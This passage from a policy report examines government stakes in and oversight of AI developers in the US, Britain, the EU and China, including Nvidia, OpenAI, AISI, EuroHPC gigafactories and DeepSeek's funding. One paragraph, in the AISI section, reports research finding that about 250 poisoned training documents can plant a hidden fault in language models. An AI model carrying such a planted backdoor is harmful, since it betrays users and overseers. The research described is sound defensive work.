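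### OpenAI's offer, Sanders's bill and "I might"

Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested to the administration in early 2025 that the government take stakes in AI companies, according to *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies* (Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary). In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper calling for a "Public Wealth Fund". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a fund that would invest in frontier developers and in businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households.

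On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5 per cent of the company. Under the plan, other leading developers, perhaps including Anthropic, Google and Meta, would also give 5 per cent. The report, carried by the Irish Times as *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), compares the plan to Alaska's public fund, which invests oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. The talks were still "conceptual", and the plan might need an act of Congress.

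OpenAI said it proposed a government stake so that the public would share the gains from AI. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the company also wanted to ease political pressure in Washington. When that report appeared, OpenAI was still waiting for officials to finish testing GPT-5.6. Altman had raised the idea more than a year earlier, so the timing is poor evidence that the offer was meant to win approval. But the government's roles as regulator and shareholder can conflict even before it owns any shares, because a company can offer them in the hope of gentler treatment and a government can be harsh in the hope of receiving them.

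Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in early June. It would have the top AI companies transfer 50 per cent of their stock to a public fund. He argues that AI is "built on the collective knowledge of humanity", so its wealth should benefit everyone. Republicans were sceptical. Trump said that he and Sanders were not far apart on some of the economics, but David Sacks, his former AI adviser, has stressed the risks of government ownership, according to Investor.bg's *Тръмп даде сигнал за интерес на правителството към собственост в АІ компании*.

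Anthropic seems to have stayed out of the talks. *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026) relays a July Reuters report to that effect, which is based on one unnamed source. Trump appears open to a stake even without an invitation from the company. When TIME asked him in the autumn about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that," according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026), published on 1 October.

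### Would Nvidia be next?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a stake in Nvidia days after the Intel deal because the company did not need financial support, according to Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*. Trump reopened the subject in November 2026, saying it was "probably not too late". On 1 December the news site Semafor reported that he was seriously considering a stake. He had not raised the idea with Nvidia, and Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* found no details of size, structure or timing.

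The government cannot acquire a stake in Nvidia as it did in Intel, by converting grants into shares, because it has not given Nvidia comparable grants, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. Buying a 5 per cent stake would cost $50 billion for every trillion dollars of Nvidia's market value, while all 30 deals on the Council on Foreign Relations list total $26.7 billion.

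The government could instead ask for shares in return for a favour such as export licences, but that would tie ownership to regulation from the start. Nvidia already owes the administration something. Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says* reports that the company's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, after Trump personally contacted the company and senior officials gave assurances that his return posed no security risk. Congress was meanwhile examining whether a cloud company in Singapore had diverted Nvidia chips to China in breach of export controls. Huang said that, to his knowledge, it had not.

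### What Congress would have to approve

| Plan | State in early December 2026 | What Congress would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, 9.9% | Completed in August 2025, with some shares in escrow | Nothing, if the administration has read the CHIPS Act correctly |
| OpenAI, 5% | Reported talks; no announced agreement | Probably pass a law to create the fund and let it pay households |
| Leading AI companies, 50% each | Sanders's bill; not law | Pass the bill |
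| Anthropic | No reported talks with the company | Provide money for a purchase, or authorise another method |
| Nvidia | Reported idea | The same |

An agency can buy shares only if Congress has given it money it may use for that purpose. If a company donated the shares, the government wouldn't need money to buy them, but it would still need an appropriation to pay dividends to households from the Treasury. If Sanders's bill compelled companies to give up stock without payment, the owners could argue that the government was taking their property and that the Constitution required it to compensate them.

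Congress has begun to consider general rules for government equity stakes. Republicans introduced a bill that would give the stakes a legal basis, according to Reason's *Trump keeps taking equity shares of private companies* (2026). Lincicome reported in August that a pending defence bill would authorise the Pentagon to take stakes, with some safeguards. He would rather Congress set terms for selling them. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, and Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute expects them to investigate the stakes in 2027.

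### Can a shareholder referee fairly?

DeHaven objects to government stakes because the state is supposed to be a neutral referee among companies, and now "has a personal stake in the teams". The 5 per cent stake OpenAI offered would be worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation investors gave the company in March 2026. If regulators delayed a model and the company lost 2 per cent of its value, the public holding would lose about $0.85 billion.

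An $850 million loss is about $6.50 for each of roughly 130 million American households, a small price for preventing a serious cyberattack. But people can't see the benefit of an attack that never happened, while anyone can look up the fall in value once the company's shares trade on an exchange. An official who had to explain the loss to Congress might well hesitate over a delay, even if it was worth it.

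One reply is that the government already has a financial interest in company profits through tax. The federal corporate tax rate is 21 per cent, so for every $79 of profit that shareholders keep, the Treasury gets $21. If OpenAI's $852 billion valuation reflects its expected profits after tax at the full rate, the Treasury's claim is worth about $226 billion, more than five times the proposed stake. The same 2 per cent loss would reduce future tax revenue by about $4.5 billion. Deductions and past losses reduce what companies pay, but the tax claim would be larger than the stake at any effective rate above about 5 per cent. Anyone who thinks a 5 per cent stake makes fair regulation impossible therefore has to explain why the larger tax interest does not.

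This is because tax applies to every company. If a delay sends OpenAI's customers to Anthropic, the Treasury loses tax from one company and gains it from the other, while a shareholder in OpenAI alone has no offsetting gain. Altman's plan for equal stakes in all the leading developers would largely solve this problem, since one holding would rise in value as another fell. But the government would still have a reason to regulate the whole industry leniently, as it already does because of tax, and it would have a new reason to protect the companies in the fund from a start-up outside it.

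The other reply is that a passive fund can be kept apart from regulators. Its managers would hold the shares, collect the dividends and have no contact with the people who test models or grant licences. That could work, but it would take more than the Intel agreement provides, which limits what the government can do as a shareholder but not what officials can do for Intel elsewhere. Lincicome cites reports that Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick pressed Apple's chief executive to use Intel's factories when he came to the White House in August 2025 to ask for tariff relief. Apple got the relief, and in June 2026 Trump announced a deal between Apple and Intel, which was still unconfirmed that August. Officials might have promoted American chipmaking without owning any shares, but the government now also had $8.9 billion invested in Intel. Sandler, in *State Capitalism in America*,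 writes that departments have promised to use state power to raise the value of their investments, which is the opposite of keeping investors apart from regulators.

A passive fund also disappoints people who want public ownership to change how companies behave. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, a critique from the left, describes the Intel deal as "capital without control, ownership without governance". If a fund used its votes to demand safer models, it would no longer be passive, and the government would be judging decisions it had helped to make. State investors in the Gulf have accepted much closer ties to the companies they own. For an American fund meant to share money with the public, broad, passive holdings managed outside the Commerce Department would answer most of DeHaven's objection, unlike a large stake in one developer held by the department that also tests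 that developer's models and controls its exports.

Neither reply deals with the president's own investments. Trump holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, according to financial disclosures cited by CBS News, and accounts in his name began buying Intel in March 2026, months after the government's purchase had sharply raised its share price. Nobody has alleged insider trading. The White House says third-party financial institutions manage his investments independently, and has also said his assets are in a trust managed by his children. It denies that the effort to reinstate Huang was a conflict of interest.

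Independent management makes it less likely that Trump directs the trades, but he can still see what he owns on his disclosure forms. Nvidia's shares rose more than 3 per cent before the market opened on 1 December, after the report that he might want the government to invest. A 3 per cent rise on a $20 million holding would be worth $600,000. There is no evidence that this influenced him, but even a scrupulously managed public fund would leave him free to make decisions that affect the price of his own shares.

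## Britain and the European Union: public compute and public oversight

Britain and the European Union have few frontier developers of their own. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and Mistral, in Paris, is much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. Both are paying for supercomputers to help domestic researchers and companies catch up, and both examine the leading companies' models. The British examiners have no legal power over developers, but EU regulators can fine them and order a model off the market.

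### Britain's public AI computers

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a small group of AI supercomputers that the British government funds and universities run. It opened in July 2025 with two machines. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100, and Dawn, at Cambridge, had 1,024 Intel chips. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* puts spending on the two machines at about £350 million by 2030. The government lists chip and server makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Dell as partners in the scheme. Applications for computing time go through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state's research funder.

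The computing time is free, but projects must take place in Britain and aim to benefit it, and awards must comply with subsidy law. A first-time user can get up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months, and a small company developing a product can get 20,000. In 2026 UKRI also offered larger scientific projects up to 1.4 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI, according to ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research*. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, that would be about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a twentieth of what is needed to train the hypothetical 500-billion-parameter model. Training it would take about eight months on the whole of Isambard-AI.

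Start-ups want far more time than AIRR can supply. In three months, applicants to the government's Sovereign AI Fund asked for more than 67 million hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI can provide about 48 million a year if every chip runs all the time. The government responded by doubling the AIRR time available to start-ups the fund supports. Until the network grows, that extra time has to come from other users, most likely university researchers.

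### The twentyfold promise

In January 2025 the government promised to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. Computer Weekly gives the goal as 420 exaflops, which implies a starting point of 21 exaflops, about the advertised peak of Isambard-AI. Reaching 420 exaflops would take roughly 109,000 of Isambard-AI's chips, slightly more than half the number Colossus had in March 2025.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the AI minister, gives the same chip numbers for April 2026 as for July 2025, so nothing changed in the first nine months. In June, Cambridge launched Zenith, a £36 million upgrade with AMD chips and about six times Dawn's performance. Even on the generous assumption that each of Dawn's chips was as powerful as one of Isambard-AI's, AIRR's computing power has less than doubled.

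Nearly all the promised growth therefore depends on a £750 million machine that the government announced that same month and plans to open in 2030. To supply the remaining 375 or so exaflops, it would have to deliver more than five times as much computing per pound as Isambard-AI, which cost about £225 million. Several years of progress in chip design could plausibly provide that. But £400 million of the budget is for specialised chips, some of them unproven next-generation designs, and a delay of a few months could push the opening past the deadline. The government could also reach 420 exaflops on paper by counting lower-precision arithmetic, which gives a higher figure for the same chip.

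Another sum of up to £750 million is for a general scientific supercomputer in Edinburgh. The government previously cancelled a machine of this kind, an exascale supercomputer expected to cost around £900 million, according to *Mapping global approaches to public compute*, a briefing for the Ada Lovelace Institute (Davies and Vipra, 2024). The next general election is due by August 2029, so a different government may have to finish paying for the AIRR machine.

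### The Sovereign AI Unit

The Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to build up British AI companies, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report. Like AIRR, it comes under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The companies it backs can get investment, computing time, and help with government procurement and visas, according to its website. The same unit can therefore own shares in a company, arrange its compute and introduce it to public-sector customers.

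*UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) lists Cursive and Ineffable Intelligence among the early recipients of the unit's support. Cosine, which the unit has also selected, is training a coding model called Lumen Sovereign, due in late 2026. Banks, defence manufacturers and BT are helping to shape the model.

Hazell works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI, and he calls the shutdown of Fable 5 "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". British companies had begun building on the model when a decision in Washington took it away. A British model would protect them from that danger, but it would run on American chips. The US government could not easily switch off a machine already in Bristol, but it could refuse export licences for the next one. Customers would probably also have to accept a weaker model, since no AIRR machine is large enough to match the leading developers. Hazell reports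 that Narayan defines sovereignty more modestly, as Britain having enough leverage to make its own choices on important technologies without owning every part of them.

### AISI and the three memoranda

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is also part of DSIT, so the technology secretary is responsible both for investing in AI companies and for testing models. AISI tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release, and looks for weaknesses in their safeguards. In 2025 it advertised a budget of £66 million a year, several times that of its American counterpart, CAISI. But it is not a regulator, and no statute requires a developer to give it a model or to wait for its results, although Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models.

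Public compute makes AISI less dependent on those companies. According to Hazell, AISI's work on Isambard-AI includes a study of data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. The researchers trained models of several sizes and found that about 250 planted documents could give any of them a hidden fault, even though the larger models had seen far more clean data. A tester that could only query finished models could not have run this experiment.

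In 2025 the British government signed memoranda of understanding with three developers whose models AISI tests. The memoranda record what the two sides intend to do, but neither side can enforce them in court.

| Developer and date | What the company offered | What the government wanted to explore | Terms touching AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Advice and research on the use of AI in the economy and public services | Using Claude in public services | Continued work on capabilities and security risks |
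| OpenAI, July | Possible investment in British data centres; a larger London office | Uses in areas such as justice, defence and education | A programme for sharing technical information |
| Google DeepMind, December | An automated materials laboratory; priority access for British scientists to its scientific models | Uses in education and public services | Joint safety research, with access to the company's models |

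All three agreements affect AISI's work, and DeepMind's offer of access could be valuable to its researchers. But none gives AISI the right to examine every major model before release, or specifies what should happen if it finds a serious danger. The commercial terms also give DSIT something to lose. If AISI published a damning report on OpenAI's next model, the technology secretary would have to weigh its findings against data centres and jobs that OpenAI had not yet delivered.

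Foxglove, a group that challenges technology companies' power, criticised the OpenAI agreement as vague. The Sovereign AI Unit arranged the Anthropic agreement, which the government announced in February 2025 together with AISI's change of name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The renamed institute would focus on security and no longer on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the loss of work on bias, but Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said AISI's work would not change. Ministers could redirect the institute without asking Parliament because no statute defines its job.

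People also move between the government and the developers. Rishi Sunak, who set up AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic in 2025. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs at the time told him not to lobby the government for the company. George Osborne, a former chancellor, now works for OpenAI and appeared on a panel about sovereign AI at London Tech Week in June 2026.

Hazell reports that, at the same event, Oliver Ilott, a former director of AISI who now oversees AI policy at DSIT, said he wanted Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy overseas models. DSIT has reason to avoid a quarrel with foreign developers, because it wants them to come to Britain and depends on their goodwill for access to unreleased models. Strict testing is still compatible with Ilott's aim, and good tests might even make ministries more willing to buy the models.

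### EuroHPC and its AI factories

The EU runs public supercomputing through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. About half of its funding comes from the Union and half from participating states, as Davies and Vipra explain. Its board consists of the European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members, according to slides from EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026). EuroHPC owns its largest machines, and a national computing centre hosts and operates each one.

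The two sides also divide the computing time. If the Union paid half the cost of a machine with 4,000 chips, EuroHPC could give users from across Europe the equivalent of 2,000 chips, and the countries that paid the other half would decide who used the rest.

An AI factory is one of these computing centres with a machine suited to AI and a staff who help users, especially start-ups and small companies, with data, software and training. Some sites get a new supercomputer and others upgrade or share an existing one. EuroHPC chose 19 factories in 16 countries in three rounds:

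- The first seven, a €1.5 billion investment, are in Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Spain and Sweden, according to Data Center Dynamics' *EuroHPC JU names seven AI factory hosting sites*.
- The next six are in Austria, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Poland and Slovenia (ActuIA's *EuroHPC selects six new sites*).
- In October 2025 EuroHPC JU (2025) added Czechia, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Romania, and second sites in Poland and Spain.

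A site may be chosen long before its machine is installed. By July 2026 EuroHPC had deployed 12 supercomputers, but several of them are older than the AI factory programme, so the total is not a count of finished factories. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI, which uses the same type. Thirteen smaller "antennas" connect users in other places to the factories.

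### Who pays for a gigafactory

An AI gigafactory would be several times larger than JUPITER, and companies would lead it. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the Union pays up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and one or more member states must at least match that contribution. The consortium that builds the gigafactory pays the rest of the equipment cost and all the running costs. This formula provides no public money for the building.

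The regulation lets EuroHPC either own, for at least five years, the share of the equipment that the Union pays for, or commit to buying computing time of the same value. EuroHPC chose the second option in its July 2026 call for bids, so the EU would be more a customer of the gigafactories than an owner. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the public money as an "anchor customer" that makes private investment less risky.

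EuroHPC plans to support up to seven gigafactories of two sizes. The funding limits below come from the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), and the chip counts come from E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*.

| | Medium site (up to four) | Large site (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, first phase to second | 25,000 to 75,000 | 40,000 to 100,000 |
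| EU money, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Equipment cost at which the full EU sum equals 17% | About €2.9 billion | About €5.9 billion |

If every project received the maximum, the EU would pay €5 billion and member states at least as much again. The Commission hopes private investors will add €20 billion, bringing the total to the €30 billion reported in headlines. Only €1 billion of the EU's money is for the first phase. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that the EU has firmly committed only about that much, because the rest depends on a long-term budget that member states have not yet agreed.

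At the beginning of December 2026, EuroHPC had not chosen any gigafactories, though it had hoped to do so by the end of 2025. Early interest was strong, with 76 proposals for 60 sites, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations*. The call set a deadline of 12 November 2026, but Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that no bids had arrived and that the deadline was moving to 3 December. The lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence of low interest, since companies usually bid at the last moment.

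National budgets seem to have been a bigger obstacle. In November EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 to give states time to complete their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called the delay "very regrettable" but said governments had asked for it, as ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports. She hoped the first projects would start within a year. Bidders for large sites then had until 30 December.

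The Spanish bid shows that a government can have several roles in one project. Its consortium includes the Spanish government, the government of Catalonia, Banco Santander, ACS, Telefónica and Multiverse Computing, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. If the bid wins, Spain will also match the EU's contribution and receive computing time in return. The regulation gives the final choice to EuroHPC's board, whose members include the participating states.

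EuroHPC JU says in guidance for member states that they "will not have any role in the evaluation and selection process". Independent experts and a financial institution are to assess the bids. This arrangement removes most of the conflict of interest if the board follows their ranking. The safeguard would be more convincing if a state whose own consortium was bidding also had to leave the room when the board voted.

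### The Commission as regulator

The Commission, through its AI Office, also supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their products. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026.

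Developers must document how they built a model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model poses "systemic risk", they must also test it for dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A model normally falls into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The AI Office can demand documents and examine a model itself. The Commission can then require changes, restrict the model or have it withdrawn. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million and €600 million for one with a turnover of €20 billion.

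None of this depends on who paid for the compute, and the gigafactory regulation allows EuroHPC to give the Union's computing time free to European projects that build open frontier models. Suppose the Union held 17 per cent of the time on a 100,000-chip site, equivalent to having 17,000 chips full time. If these were no faster than H100s, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 17 days. An EU-funded project could therefore easily produce a model with systemic risk in the legal sense. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

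Formally, the AI Office would have to treat the project like any other developer, but it has considerable discretion over which models to examine first, how long to give a developer to fix a fault and how large a fine to propose. Virkkunen is responsible for both the gigafactories and the AI Act. The AI Office belongs to the Commission department that promotes European technology, and has had units for encouraging innovation as well as for safety and compliance. Officials who had announced an EU-backed model as a success would find it awkward to restrict it a few months later.

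Supplying the compute could also give the Commission more power over a small developer than the Act does. Training the hypothetical 500-billion-parameter model would take those 17,000 chips about 11 weeks, or 31 million chip-hours. At €2 an hour, that would be worth more than €60 million, four times the maximum fine for a developer with a turnover below €500 million. A hint that the next award was in doubt might get a faster response than a formal investigation. It would also be harder to challenge, because a developer can appeal a fine in court but has no right to free computing time.

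The regulation gives the Commission and the states funding each gigafactory seats on its public governance body. The consortium needs this body's approval for a change of ownership or purpose, or for a sensitive agreement with foreign users. The body does not approve safety decisions about the models that customers train there. This is sensible, since otherwise the Commission would approve a model at the data centre and then judge it again as regulator. The regulation calls for extra conflict-of-interest safeguards when a technology supplier such as a chipmaker joins a consortium, but it has no equivalent for the Commission's two roles in governing gigafactories and regulating models.

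### Mistral as the test case

Mistral has more ties to the state than any other leading European developer. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, bought shares in Mistral's first funding round in 2023 and invested again in September 2025. Its stake appears to be small. In the 2025 round, the Dutch company ASML provided €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion that Mistral raised, at a valuation of €11.7 billion.

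The French state is also a customer. A framework agreement announced in January 2026 gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models. France and Germany have also planned to use Mistral's technology, with the German software company SAP, in public administration.

Mistral has also used EU-funded compute. When it released its first model in 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, EuroHPC's supercomputer in Bologna, for their resources and help. That model had only about 7 billion parameters, and the AI Act was not yet in force, so the episode is weak evidence of how the AI Office would behave now. The office's handling of a large new model trained at a gigafactory would be much stronger evidence.

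The EU has one advantage over Britain and the United States: the government that invests in and buys from an AI company is not the body that regulates it. France owns shares in Mistral and signs contracts with it, but the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. A French minister who wanted Mistral to succeed could not order the Commission's AI Office to leave it alone. The Commission also would not lose money if Mistral's share price fell, though it would lose one of its best examples of European technology.

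France can still try to change the rules. In late 2023, during negotiations over the AI Act, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding duties for the most general models. Mistral was lobbying for lighter rules, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was one of its advisers and shareholders. He denied any conflict of interest. The final law kept binding duties, so France and Mistral did not get everything they wanted. A French government with no stake in Mistral might have made the same argument, because it would still want a French developer to do well.

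Favouritism in enforcement would be harder to see. Suppose the AI Office gave Mistral six months to repair its safety testing after giving an American developer three. The office might be fairly allowing for Mistral's smaller staff, or it might be protecting a European company. Outsiders could tell which only if the Commission published its reasons in both cases. Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the code of practice that the Commission uses to judge compliance, so officials at least have a common standard. They also have a diplomatic reason to apply it evenly, since American politicians already accuse the EU of aiming its digital laws at American companies.

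### Different kinds of independence

The European Parliament proposed in 2023 to make the AI Office a separate EU body with its own legal personality. The final AI Act kept it inside the Commission, where it benefits from the Commission's lawyers and experience of large investigations. The Act provides two outside checks on the office. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a dangerous model, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

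The court is a better check on excessive punishment of companies than on leniency that harms the public. A developer can appeal a fine, but an ordinary citizen would struggle to get a judge to review the matter if the AI Office quietly decided not to investigate. The scientific panel is the better protection against leniency, provided its members are willing to criticise a model that the Commission has helped to fund.

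AISI has less power to abuse than the Commission, because it cannot punish a developer or excuse one from a legal duty. Political pressure would affect what it tested, what it published and how bluntly it wrote. Developers can respond to a harsh report by sharing less with AISI next time. The Commission's powers make its conflict of roles more serious than Britain's, but its AI Office can demand access, so its examiners depend less on the companies they examine.

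Britain could give AISI more power without a new regulator by attaching conditions to public support. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) recommends that governments insulate public compute strategies from industry lobbying and consider setting conditions for users. An earlier briefing by Davies and Vipra lists safety requirements as one possibility. DSIT could require any company that receives a large AIRR award, or money from the Sovereign AI Unit, to give AISI its model before release. This would cover developers such as Cosine, and companies would know the terms before accepting support. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not need AIRR, so imposing the same requirement on them would take an act of Parliament.

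## China: private developers under state direction

China's best-known frontier developers are private companies. Alibaba is a listed internet group, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot and Zhipu (now also called Z.ai) began as start-ups. They are close behind the American leaders. CAISI, the US testing office, concluded in May 2026 that DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed the best US models by about eight months, according to Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026).

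The state did not found these companies. Reuters' *DeepSeek secures funding for future growth* (2026) reports that DeepSeek refused outside money for years and relied on High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. But the government has built up many ways to direct private developers, which is why Sitaraman and Parek classify China as state-corporate fusion. Some of these powers rest on published law, others on ownership, and a few on little more than a phone call from an official.

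### Permission to launch

The state's most formal power is registration. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The measures apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt research that never reaches the Chinese public. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm. In practice, this requirement covers general-purpose chatbots.

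Technical guidance from February 2024, much of which later became a national standard, set out the test. The developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. Most of the risks concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, rather than the dangers CAISI tests for.

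By the end of March 2025 the CAC had registered 346 services. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, when the first group of companies got approval. Developers know about the approval requirement in advance, unlike the request that delayed GPT-5.6.

### State money, mostly without votes

China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, set up in early 2025, has about $8.8 billion. In May 2026, Tech Times reported that the fund would lead DeepSeek's first outside funding round. It ultimately contributed about 980 million yuan of the roughly 51 billion raised, while Liang contributed about 20 billion, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), which draws on company records and press reports.

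The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* notes that only the state fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. Tencent, the battery maker CATL and other outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year ban on selling. But the fund bought less than 0.3 per cent of the company, at a valuation of about 350 billion yuan, so it can't outvote anyone.

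State investors put far more into the second round, which raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) in October 2026. Their share of the money rose from 2 per cent to about 27 per cent, and China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and others each invested between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan, according to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*. At the round's valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, their combined investment equals about 4.6 per cent of DeepSeek.

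These investors got no votes either. They invested through another partnership, which owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. The manager of such a partnership controls it, however small the manager's stake. Here the manager is a company that has a 0.0001 per cent interest and belongs almost entirely to Liang. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that some state investors stayed out because they would not accept this structure, and that those who joined had almost no room to negotiate and received limited information. This suggests that the state cannot simply take what it wants from DeepSeek.

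Local governments have invested too. In March 2025 Zhipu raised money from state-owned investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Cities usually want jobs and a local office in return, and their competition for start-ups gives developers some bargaining power.

### The one per cent share

A special management share is a small holding, usually about 1 per cent, that comes with a board seat or a say over certain decisions. It gives the state much more influence for its money than an ordinary shareholding would. The Cyberspace Administration of China's 2017 rules on internet news provide for such shares in qualifying news services, and the state has since taken them in subsidiaries of several internet companies.

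In April 2021 a company owned by three state entities, one of them a fund set up by the CAC, bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary for a reported 2 million yuan. The buyer could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. ByteDance owns TikTok and develops the Doubao models. In early 2023 press reports described a similar 1 per cent holding in an Alibaba media subsidiary.

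These holdings are in companies that run news and video platforms, and there seems to be no public record of one in DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu. The state built the system to control what people read. Its director at a ByteDance subsidiary could presumably object to a chatbot's political answers, but outsiders don't know whether that director has ever influenced the training or release of a model.

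### Public compute and who uses it

Chinese governments also supply computing power. Since 2022 a national plan called "East Data, West Computing" has directed data centres towards eight hubs, many of them in the sparsely populated west, where land and electricity are cheaper. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main economic planning agency, leads the plan. Its long-term aim is a network that lets a user in Shanghai rent idle chips in Gansu as easily as they buy electricity. China's latest five-year plan adds government purchases of computing services, compute leasing, and national monitoring and dispatch of capacity, according to The Cairo Review.

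City governments subsidise users of compute through vouchers that pay part of a company's bill for renting chips, on terms each government sets. Shenzhen announced up to 500 million yuan a year for vouchers covering at most half of a contract, or 60 per cent for start-ups, with a limit of 10 million yuan. At the standard rate, the largest voucher would support a contract of 20 million yuan, or about $3 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy 1.5 million hours, which can keep a start-up going but is too little for a frontier training run. The hypothetical 500-billion-parameter model would need about 20 times as much.

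No public figure shows how much AI compute the Chinese state owns, but the three state-owned telecoms companies report their own. For the end of 2024, China Telecom reported 35 exaflops, China Mobile about 29 and China Unicom 17. If all three measured at 16-bit precision, their total of roughly 81 exaflops equals about 80,000 H100s, less than half of Colossus a few months later. The industry ministry put the whole country's AI compute at 788 exaflops in mid-2025, so the three companies owned perhaps a tenth of it. This estimate is rough because the figures are six months apart, and it leaves out the centres that cities and other state firms own.

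Much of the new capacity stood idle, with press reports in 2025 putting use at only 20 to 30 per cent in many data centres. Local governments had encouraged companies with little AI experience to build them, often with too few chips in one place to train a large model, or too far from customers to respond quickly. Use may have risen since. According to 杨, DeepSeek doubled the target for its second round partly because prices for Nvidia's best chips kept rising, which suggests that China has few good chips to spare.

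None of the four developers is publicly known to have trained a flagship model on state-owned machines:

- **DeepSeek** trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips, in a period when High-Flyer was paying for its computing. The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* reports that it is now spending more on data centres.
- **Alibaba** has its own cloud business, one of the largest in China.
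- **Moonshot** counts Alibaba among its main investors, and part of that investment reportedly came as cloud credits.
- **Zhipu** buys computing from outside suppliers. Its ties to city governments make it the likeliest of the four to have used public capacity, but that is a guess.

The telecoms companies matter more for running finished models, and China Telecom has also trained models of its own, called TeleChat, on Chinese chips.

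### State customers and Chinese chips

The state can also steer developers by choosing what to buy. The central government owns about a hundred large companies through a commission called SASAC. SASAC appoints many of their managers, grades their performance, and has told them to adopt AI and expand their computing capacity, though no law makes them buy Chinese models. In February 2025, all three telecoms companies in this group began offering DeepSeek's models on their cloud platforms.

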